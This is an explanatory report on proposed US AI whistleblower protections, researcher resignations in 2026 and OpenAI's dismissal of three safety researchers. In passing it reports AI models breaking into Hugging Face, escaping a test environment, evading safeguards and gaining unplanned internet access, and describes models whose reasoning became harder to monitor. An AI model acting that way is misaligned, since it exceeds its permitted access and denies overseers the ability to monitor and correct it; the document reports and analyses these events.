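Congress passes a defence authorisation bill almost every year, and senators often try to attach other proposals to it as amendments. On 24 June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons submitted one such amendment, SA 6115. Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as nearly identical to those in S. 1792. They also say it extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors, so the difference is probably small.

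The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning the Senate could consider it. It came too late for the bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had approved by 16 June. On 8 December the committee released a text negotiated from that bill and the one the House had passed in July.

Negotiators could have added the whistleblower provisions during those talks, but their inclusion is unconfirmed. The committee's announcement does not mention them, and none of the nine division titles in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) refers to AI, though any division could include the provisions in a short section. The House and Senate released separate versions of the bill that day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026)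 reported that they still differed.

S. 1792 went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and does not appear to have advanced since. Any bill not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The Great American AI Act and the bills that followed

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined whistleblower protection with safety rules for large developers and a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft's safety rules defined catastrophe by the same casualty and damage thresholds as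 SB 53.

According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, including their whistleblower standards. State attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. A federal rule would cover workers in states with no AI law, but it could replace SB 53's protection for Californians with something narrower.

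Some state protection would probably survive, because New York's section 740 and California's section 1102.5 are general employment laws, not laws about developing AI. Section 1102.5 also covers reports of federal violations, so it could protect a Californian who reports a breach of the new federal rules.

S. 1792 does not block any state law, which helps explain why someone can support it and oppose the draft. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, endorsed S. 1792 in a press release from the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025). He called the draft's restrictions on states a "generational mistake".

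The draft's sponsors had released it for comment before a formal introduction. In July, part of it became a separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes that bill as proposing audits and transparency reports. It is uncertain whether the bill kept the draft's whistleblower standards, or whether two later proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, contain whistleblower clauses. None of the three had become law by early December.

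All three could still make Grassley's bill, S. 1792, more useful. Each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*. Employees would then have an obvious agency to contact. All three would also add federal rules for AI companies, and Grassley's bill would protect anyone who reported a breach of those rules.

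A narrower bill could help in cases of deception. In October 2026, Trahan and two colleagues introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The FTC polices false claims to consumers, so the bill might protect someone who reported that an AI company had lied about testing a product, but it would be less useful to someone whose company had been honest about a dangerous product.

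### The gaps that supporters see

Supporters of S. 1792 mostly complain that it is too weak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said on Lawfare's podcast *A Right to Warn* that he saw no giveaway to industry in it, and that "at most" it did not go far enough. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) proposed detailed amendments in their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

Their first proposal is to delete "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill, a phrase they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. This slightly overstates the burden, because the bill protects a whistleblower who reasonably believes both. But they are right that nobody knows what an appropriate response is, and that a company could point to a superficial one.

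The bill also leaves out many outside evaluators, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. A researcher at an evaluation organisation is paid by that organisation, not by the AI company whose model she tests. If she reported that the company had misrepresented her results, the company could end her access and the bill would not help her. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

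They cite Sarbanes-Oxley as a warning about narrow definitions. Grassley and Patrick Leahy, who helped write the law, complained in 2010 that the Labor Department's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases. Many of those workers lost because they worked for private subsidiaries of listed companies. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries that year.

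It is also uncertain whether courts would count equity as back pay. Suppose an engineer earns $550,000 a year, half of it in equity, and is out of work for a year after the company fires her. Double back pay would be $1.1 million if a court counted the equity and $550,000 if it did not. The smaller sum would only replace what she lost, and it would not cover any rise in the value of the shares. Gitau and colleagues would name equity in the clause on back pay.

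They would also ban contracts that discourage reports, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does. S. 1792 would make such a contract unenforceable against a protected whistleblower, but a company could still ask employees to sign one, and employees who thought it was binding would stay silent.

The table lists their other main proposals.

| Subject | S. 1792 as introduced | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of state AI laws | Not covered | Protect reports of them, including to state officials |
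| Helping a colleague report, or refusing an unlawful order | No explicit protection | Protect both |
| Proof of retaliation | The worker shows that the report contributed | Presume retaliation within 90 days of the report |
| Work visas | Not mentioned | Permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable during the case |
| Punishment for retaliation | None beyond what the worker receives | Fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, and prison for individuals in serious cases |
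| Going public | No protection | Protection if official channels fail or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious |

The fines would influence a company's decisions most. A company with $5 billion in revenue could pay $50 million for one violation, far more than it would normally owe a single employee. The prison terms, up to five years in aggravated cases, seem less necessary and might reduce support for the bill.

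Gitau and colleagues also want a way to keep whistleblowers in their jobs while their cases continue. The airline procedure already does this in part by letting the Labor Department order reinstatement after a preliminary finding in the worker's favour. A worker on a visa might still have to leave the country before the department made that finding.

### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that whistleblowers could expose trade secrets. Gantt describes a trade-off between protecting useful disclosures and protecting companies' legitimate secrets. Grassley's bill limits the risk by protecting only reports made inside the company or to the government. But it does not require recipients to keep a report confidential, and a congressional office could leak it.

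The bill may also protect the employee too little. It covers only a "lawful act" of providing information, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity for reporting suspected violations of law, but not for reporting dangers that break no law. A company could therefore argue that an employee who sent a senator secret test results about a lawful product had acted unlawfully. Congress could fix both problems by extending the immunity to reports of danger and requiring officials to protect secrets. Until then, it would be safer for an employee to describe the danger without attaching the files.

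National security raises a similar difficulty, because a report that explains how to steal a model would be valuable to a foreign spy, and some AI companies work on classified projects. The bill protects only lawful acts, which should exclude illegal disclosures of classified information, but it sets out no secure route for reporting a danger within a classified project. Supporters can reply that a security hole is more dangerous when a company ignores it, and that an employee can report it to a law enforcement agency. That is a good argument for protecting such reports, but Congress should still specify who may receive classified ones.

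Employers may also fear that staff will present ordinary disagreements as whistleblowing, an objection business groups raised to SB 53. A researcher who loses an argument about a launch could write to a senator and then blame her next poor review on the letter. The test limits this somewhat, because she needs reasonable grounds to believe in a specific danger. The law would also leave the launch decision with the company and forbid only retaliation. Even so, the company would need strong evidence to discipline her for something else, which would make some poor performers harder to manage.

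The best argument for keeping "failure to appropriately respond" is that safety teams find dangers every week, and the phrase separates those the company is handling from those it is neglecting. But it also makes the employee guess how a court will judge the company's response. It would be fairer to protect her report and let the agency that receives it decide whether the company has done enough.

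A company could face both federal and state claims over the same dismissal. Employers already manage this overlap under Sarbanes-Oxley, which applies alongside state whistleblower laws. A single national standard would be simpler, but workers in California and New York would lose protection unless that standard was at least as strong as their states' laws.

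## Researchers who resigned and spoke publicly in 2026

Grassley's bill would protect workers who warn a manager, a regulator or Congress. Several AI researchers who quit in 2026 warned the public instead. Politicians and reporters called some of them whistleblowers, but their actions differed. A few revealed facts that their companies had kept private. Others gave an expert opinion about dangers already in the news, or objected to a policy that the company had announced.

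### Two departures in February

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week of each other that month. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its approach to advertising in ChatGPT. She said an "erosion of OpenAI's own principles to maximise engagement" might already be underway, and she feared that advertising would speed it up. Because OpenAI had announced its advertising plans and promised that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers, outsiders could judge her argument without inside information. It is unclear whether she had first raised it inside the company.

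Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which worked on preventing people from using Claude to make biological weapons. He wrote in his resignation letter that the world was "in peril" from "a whole series of interconnected crises", Gizmodo reported. According to the blog post *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First*, he also wrote that people at Anthropic often found it hard to let their values guide their actions. Sharma was well placed to know whether Anthropic had neglected safety work, but he didn't identify any specific decision as wrong. Readers could not tell whether the company had broken a commitment or only disappointed him, and Anthropic had no specific allegation to answer.

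### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing that progress. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were not yet asking any company to slow down.

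The signatories had the support of their companies' leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories also revealed no secrets. Anthropic had already announced in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

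The new information was how many insiders were worried. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list the same day, when 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Nearly a quarter had withheld their names from a statement that two of the largest employers supported. Some may just have wanted privacy, but others probably doubted that their employer would welcome their signature.

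Joshua Achiam signed this statement, although he had criticised the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 because he thought it would encourage leaks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. Zvi agreed that it was deliberately ambiguous, but thought stronger wording would have meant fewer signatures.

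### Jacob Coxon's resignation

One of the signatories, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said staff at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

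Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would vest, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

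He thought Anthropic's safety work was genuine but inadequate, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He was therefore not accusing the company of a hidden breach. Axios does not mention an earlier complaint to his managers. A complaint might have achieved little, since Amodei had signed the same statement in July and presumably already knew the argument.

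Neither company replied immediately to the Associated Press, but two senior Anthropic researchers publicly answered Coxon and agreed with much of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another team leader, said he was speaking for himself, not the company, and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

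### The New York hearing

On 5 October Coxon testified voluntarily before the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely under subpoena. Coxon said that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at AI companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026).

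Turner described trying to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon from inside the company by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. By his account, Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. He had already told this story in a July essay about why he left.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent their own witnesses, who stressed their companies' commitment to safety and were open to some of the council's proposals. The speaker, Julie Menin, asked them to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1% or 20%, because neither was "remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer's answer was more reasonable than Menin suggested,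 since nobody can measure that probability precisely. But it did not address Coxon's claim about unchecked code, which an outside reviewer could test.

### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson, who said he had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that OpenAI's culture was "broken". The company found problems by releasing models and then improved its safeguards, a method that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Robinson warned that the failures were growing as models became more capable, and cited the Hugging Face break-in.

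He wanted AI companies to meet standards as strict as those for nuclear power. 650 KENI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) does not mention whether he had proposed this inside OpenAI. It reports company spokesman Drew Pusateri's reply that OpenAI ensures its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage.

Pusateri's reply is hard to accept after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that summer and the company took days to connect them to the break-in. But Robinson's comparison with nuclear power also has a weakness. Nuclear engineers know fairly well how a reactor fails, while AI developers have learned about some failures only by using the models. OpenAI could defend gradual release for that reason when a chatbot might give bad advice. The defence is much weaker for a model that can break into other companies, because its first failure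 may harm people who never agreed to take part in the experiment.

### Which of them were whistleblowers

In *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, Chen (2026) reports that Menin called the hearing's witnesses whistleblowers. The term fits only those whose testimony disclosed something new.

Turner's account of the Pentagon contract fits the definition of whistleblowing best, because outsiders could not have known that Google signed it during an internal review. Google may not have broken any rule by doing so. Coxon's remark about unchecked code also qualifies, although it was general and he had worked at only two of the companies. His forecast that humanity will lose control was an expert warning based largely on public facts, and so was most of his original post. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, arguably told the public more than Coxon did by describing the state of the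 company's alignment work.

Hitzig objected to a policy. Robinson's objection was also mostly to a policy, since OpenAI openly describes and defends its practice of gradual release. The July signatories asked the government for help, with their employers' approval.

A pretraining researcher's opinion about the pace of progress is worth hearing even if he reveals nothing. But whether a warning reveals anything matters to an employee who is thinking of following his example, because most whistleblower laws protect reports of a violation or a specific danger made to particular recipients. New York's section 740 treats an elected local council as a public body, so it might protect someone employed in New York who told the council about a skipped safety test. A general prediction of extinction might be too speculative to qualify, and a post on X would not be protected.

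### What the resignations changed

The largest effect anyone has claimed for Coxon's resignation is on the US Senate. On 10 September, Semafor reported that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill "motivated largely" by the resignation, citing people with knowledge of their talks (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The senators expected to introduce the bill as early as the following week, but on 5 October ABC News still described Congress as inactive on AI regulation.

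Coxon had resigned only two days before that report. Three senators from two parties are unlikely to have gone from no interest to a draft in that time, so his resignation probably sped up work that earlier events had prompted. His posts also gave the senators a simple public reason to act, which people close to the talks may have preferred to mention.

The summer's security incidents had already pushed Congress towards AI legislation. Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, wrote to Altman in September about a planned investigation, with questions about the Hugging Face attack. Bernie Sanders, who had called for AI safeguards before, did respond directly to Coxon by promising a bill to ban superintelligence, which he introduced later that month.

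The companies' main changes also have other explanations. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some evaluations during the summer, before Coxon left. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk said days after his resignation that they agreed AI development should slow down, but Altman had told reporters much the same in July, and Pachocki had called for a slowdown two days before Coxon resigned. OpenAI paused its most advanced training again on 20 September because a research model had gained limited internet access. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before Robinson's essay, after the model did poorly in safety tests.

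If Coxon influenced any change, it was most likely Altman's promise on 12 September to give third-party evaluators more access, though NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes the promise as a response to safety concerns in general. By early October, Anthropic had warned of possible "existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its stock market listing, according to a headline in The Straits Times. An investor had publicly urged Anthropic to do so the day after Coxon resigned. But companies have to disclose serious risks to investors anyway, so Anthropic might well have included the warning without him.

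NPR notes that the Hugging Face attack contributed to Coxon's decision to resign, so the two causes can't be fully separated. Still, the February departures offer a rough comparison. Sharma was more senior in safety work than Coxon, but he resigned before the break-ins, and his letter drew mockery online. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had already said what Coxon was saying. The incidents had made Coxon's warning easier to believe. He also wrote more plainly than Sharma, and within about a day two of his former colleagues confirmed part of what he said.

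### Leaving or staying

A researcher who resigns can criticise the company without risking being fired. Because Coxon left before his equity vested, his warning was also harder to dismiss as marketing. But researchers who resign are still bound by any confidentiality agreement they signed, so they gain more freedom to express opinions than to disclose facts.

Researchers who resign lose access to their company's later work. Coxon can describe how Anthropic worked in September, but he will not see its next model from the inside. Robinson gave up more, because he can no longer influence what OpenAI includes in the safety report for a launch. Former staff also lose most internal channels for raising concerns, since OpenAI's reporting policy covers them only where EU law requires it.

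Some people can speak frankly and stay, as Hubinger and Marks did. Marks said he stays at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make the worst outcomes less likely. It probably helped that Anthropic had endorsed the July statement and that its leaders shared their view. An employee who contradicts the company on a specific launch has less reason to feel safe. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, including Jasmine Wang, who coined the term "pacing" and signed the statement. All three dispute OpenAI's reasons.

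Staying does not guarantee influence. Turner got a detailed proposal to the head of Google DeepMind but still failed to stop the contract. The attempt made his account much stronger when he left, because he could show that he had offered the company an alternative.

The choice therefore depends on what the person knows. Someone with a general fear about the race between companies loses little by resigning to say so, especially if the job gives them no say over safety. Someone who knows of a skipped test should usually report it before resigning, while they can still answer an investigator's questions and check whether anyone fixes the problem.

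### Help before deciding

The most useful first step for an employee is usually to see an employment or whistleblower lawyer who does not work for the company. The lawyer can work out which law covers the concern, who the employee may report it to, and how soon the employee must file a complaint if the company retaliates. The lawyer can also explain which documents the employee may keep, a question that arose after Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell. Conversations with a lawyer are normally privileged, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects some disclosures of trade secrets to a lawyer. The Signals Network and the National Whistleblower Center help people find legal support.

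A lawyer usually cannot judge whether a technical worry is justified. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs a free service for this called Third Opinion. An insider asks a question anonymously, and AIWI finds independent experts to answer it. The insider is not supposed to send confidential information.

The San Francisco engineer who doubts an outdated biological-weapons test could ask the experts whether such results normally still hold after further training. She may decide that there is nothing to report if they say yes, or go to Compliance with a better argument if they say no. But they can answer only in general terms, because she cannot show them the model or the results. And if very few people know about the test, even a general question might identify her if it reached the company.

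A worker often sees only part of what is wrong. Psst.org, a nonprofit for technology workers, lets them leave information in an encrypted online "safe", and its legal team looks for others with related concerns. Those people can then decide whether to come forward together. Two engineers who each know of one missing test might find that their company has been skipping tests regularly, and they would be harder to single out than one person. A match may never come, so the service is a poor choice when a launch is two days away. Depositing company documents could also breach a confidentiality agreement, so it would be wise to ask a lawyer first.

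Menin encouraged current and former employees to contact the council confidentially, and she has sponsored a bill that would pay whistleblowers part of any fines recovered from AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The bill would pay whistleblowers only if a company had broken the law, so it would not help someone like Coxon, who warned about companies that may have been acting legally.

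## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information more than once. The three say OpenAI's reasons were pretexts. They had meant to stay at the company, unlike Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and then warned the public. Korbak and Balesni's jobs included talking to outside safety organisations, and much of the dispute is about what that allowed them to say.

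### What the three worked on

All three had studied whether people can tell what an AI model is doing. Many models solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning step by step, in a "chain of thought" that a person or another program can check for signs of bad intent. VentureBeat's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sound alarm* describes a 2025 position paper in which researchers from several companies warned that this monitoring "may be fragile". Korbak and colleagues write that the three started that paper before they joined OpenAI. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was a co-author.

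At OpenAI, Korbak looked into why the reasoning of the company's Astra models had become harder for people to follow (a drop in "monitorability"). He was also the technical point of contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records of the break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

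Balesni, a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research, also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and he led an effort to get AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models monitorable. Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. She co-led its work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

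By September the three researchers' subject had become awkward for OpenAI. On 1 September, The Information published an article about the technique behind Astra and the security concerns it raised. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had released a model it admitted was harder to monitor, only weeks after its agents had evaded safeguards and hacked other firms. Balesni, Korbak and Wang deny leaking the story to The Information and say they don't know who did. They say the leak undermined their attempt to agree on limits with other companies.

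### From the dismissals to OpenAI's reply

On 12 September, Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of the month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI fired the three researchers two days later. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but a company can welcome evaluators and still object to what a particular employee tells those evaluators.

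*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Korbak as saying that, on his last day, OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told the press that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

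The researchers stayed silent for a week. On 7 October an OpenAI research leader sent staff a memo about the dismissals, which the company later gave to NPR. The next day the three published a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI responded publicly on 9 October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company also referred to "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

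### The two accounts, person by person

OpenAI has not published a separate case against each researcher. The reasons in the table are those the researchers say the company gave them.

| | Reason from OpenAI, as the researcher reports it | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
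| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any, removed sensitive details from documents and checked with his managers |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked |

Korbak says OpenAI gave him the reason for his dismissal orally, without saying which messages it objected to or when he had sent them. OpenAI did not mention METR when it explained the dismissals to Fortune. But it told NPR, in NPR's paraphrase, that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that the work was at least part of the complaint, which lends some support to Korbak's account. METR declined to comment.

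Balesni's defence depends partly on his judgement of what was sensitive. Leopold Aschenbrenner had also removed what he considered confidential from a document before sharing it in about 2023, and OpenAI still objected to a line he had left in. Balesni's defence is stronger if his managers approved the documents he sent out. Korbak and colleagues write that he "checked in with his reporting line" and discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and that he understood they supported it. But executives can support a project without approving every document, so the emails would matter.

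Wang's account should be the easiest to check. She says the executive's messages appeared unlabelled in her own inbox and she clicked on a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. OpenAI should have her first request to IT, her message to the executive and perhaps a record of which emails she opened. Firing her was very harsh if she opened one email by mistake and reported it at once, but her explanation fails if she opened many.

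OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, but it did not make clear whether each of them had.

### The Signal messages

More details of OpenAI's suspicions emerged later in October. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, names the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with him were set to delete automatically.

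The setting proves little about what they wrote. Either person in a Signal chat can switch it on, and many people use it for ordinary privacy. But it would also suit someone leaking secrets, and it leaves an investigator without the messages that might have cleared them. Redwood was one of two organisations OpenAI had invited to study the break-in, so some contact between its staff and Korbak was to be expected.

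Both sides could be telling the truth. OpenAI's reporting policy lists the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct, so the three could have broken a rule by discussing work on Signal even if they revealed nothing confidential. How strictly OpenAI enforced the rule would then matter. The rule would look like an excuse if much of the safety team used Signal with outside researchers and only these three lost their jobs over it, but like a fair reason if OpenAI had warned them and they carried on.

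OpenAI also had reason to worry about spying and leaks. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Details of how Astra works would be valuable to a competitor, and The Information had recently published some.

### What evidence is missing

The letter, the researchers' posts and OpenAI's statements are public. The findings of OpenAI's investigation, the messages it relied on and the instructions OpenAI gave Korbak for dealing with METR are not public. Of these, the instructions could be the most useful. Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time", while OpenAI says its policies were clear. A dated copy of the rules that applied in August would show which account is more accurate.

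The researchers also mention a rumour inside the company that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They believe the rumour is mistaken and say that nobody at OpenAI raised it with them, so they had no chance to respond.

OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish its evidence. Publishing it could reveal the information the company wants to protect, or expose colleagues who took part in the investigation. But OpenAI could have given the three researchers its reasons privately and in writing. Korbak says it put nothing in writing, and Balesni has invited the company to send them its specific concerns, though he expects it won't. An employee who receives a written accusation can point to an email that disproves it, or realise that the company is right. Without a written accusation, Korbak can reply only that talking to METR was his job.

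The public evidence does not show whether the dismissals were justified, but it suggests that OpenAI handled them badly, unless it gave the researchers more detail than they have acknowledged. Google made a similar mistake with Timnit Gebru when it refused to give her its objections to her paper in writing.

### The letter's requests and the effect on other staff

The researchers asked OpenAI for three things:

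- Keep the promise to embed outside safety auditors, and do not use the dismissals as an excuse to end or restrict METR's work.
- Preserve monitorability, and do not go ahead with developments that reduce it further while safety depends on it.
- Support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations, with clear rules on how staff may work with them.

OpenAI's research leader wrote in the memo that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. In its public statement, OpenAI praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and in November it signed agreements with four organisations, so it did not abandon outside evaluation altogether after the dismissals.

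The agreement on monitorability is worth less. OpenAI said that keeping models monitorable would take a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. The researchers had asked for more than that. They wanted OpenAI and other leading companies to stop making their models harder to monitor, and they quoted Pachocki's view that monitorability was "trending in a negative direction". According to Koch and his co-authors, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a race towards models nobody could monitor. OpenAI also does not appear to have published the clear rules on outside contact that the three requested.

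The researchers say that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the claim but no independent evidence for it, and no survey of OpenAI's staff on the question appears to be public. The three had left the company and had an obvious interest in making the claim. It is still plausible, because a colleague who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may decide to avoid METR altogether, even when a frank answer would help its investigation. OpenAI's assurance that it does not fire people for raising concerns would not do much to reassure this colleague, who is afraid of breaking an information rule by accident.

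### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

Wang wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". She did not name anyone in that remark, but there had been another disputed dismissal in January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", a planned version of ChatGPT that would allow sexual content for adults.

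The company says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the people still working there draw conclusions from this.

OpenAI's accusation against her is more specific than any it has made publicly against Korbak or Balesni, but outsiders can't test it without knowing when the male employee complained and whether he had a stake in the launch. A complaint made before she objected to adult mode would support OpenAI's account. A complaint made just after the argument by a member of the launch team would need much closer examination, though it could still be true.

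California's SB 53 would probably not have protected her objections. Sexual content that reaches children is a serious harm, but it does not easily fit the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 would have helped only if she reasonably believed that the launch would break a law, such as one protecting minors.

### Questions from Congress

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had been questioning OpenAI about its security incidents since August. In a letter published on 2 September, he called the company's answers "insufficient" and complained that it had not released the logs he had asked for (Representative Casar's office, 2026).

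On 29 October he led a group of 20 House Democrats who asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them, Constantin reports. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They urged Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. A letter from individual members cannot compel the company to answer, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline.

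The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Constantin does not name the two employees, so they may not have been among the three whom OpenAI later fired.

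On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the break-in with its new monitoring systems, which flagged it more than 30 hours in advance. The result suggests that the two employees were right. It also shows what a company can lose by doing too little about a warning from its own staff.

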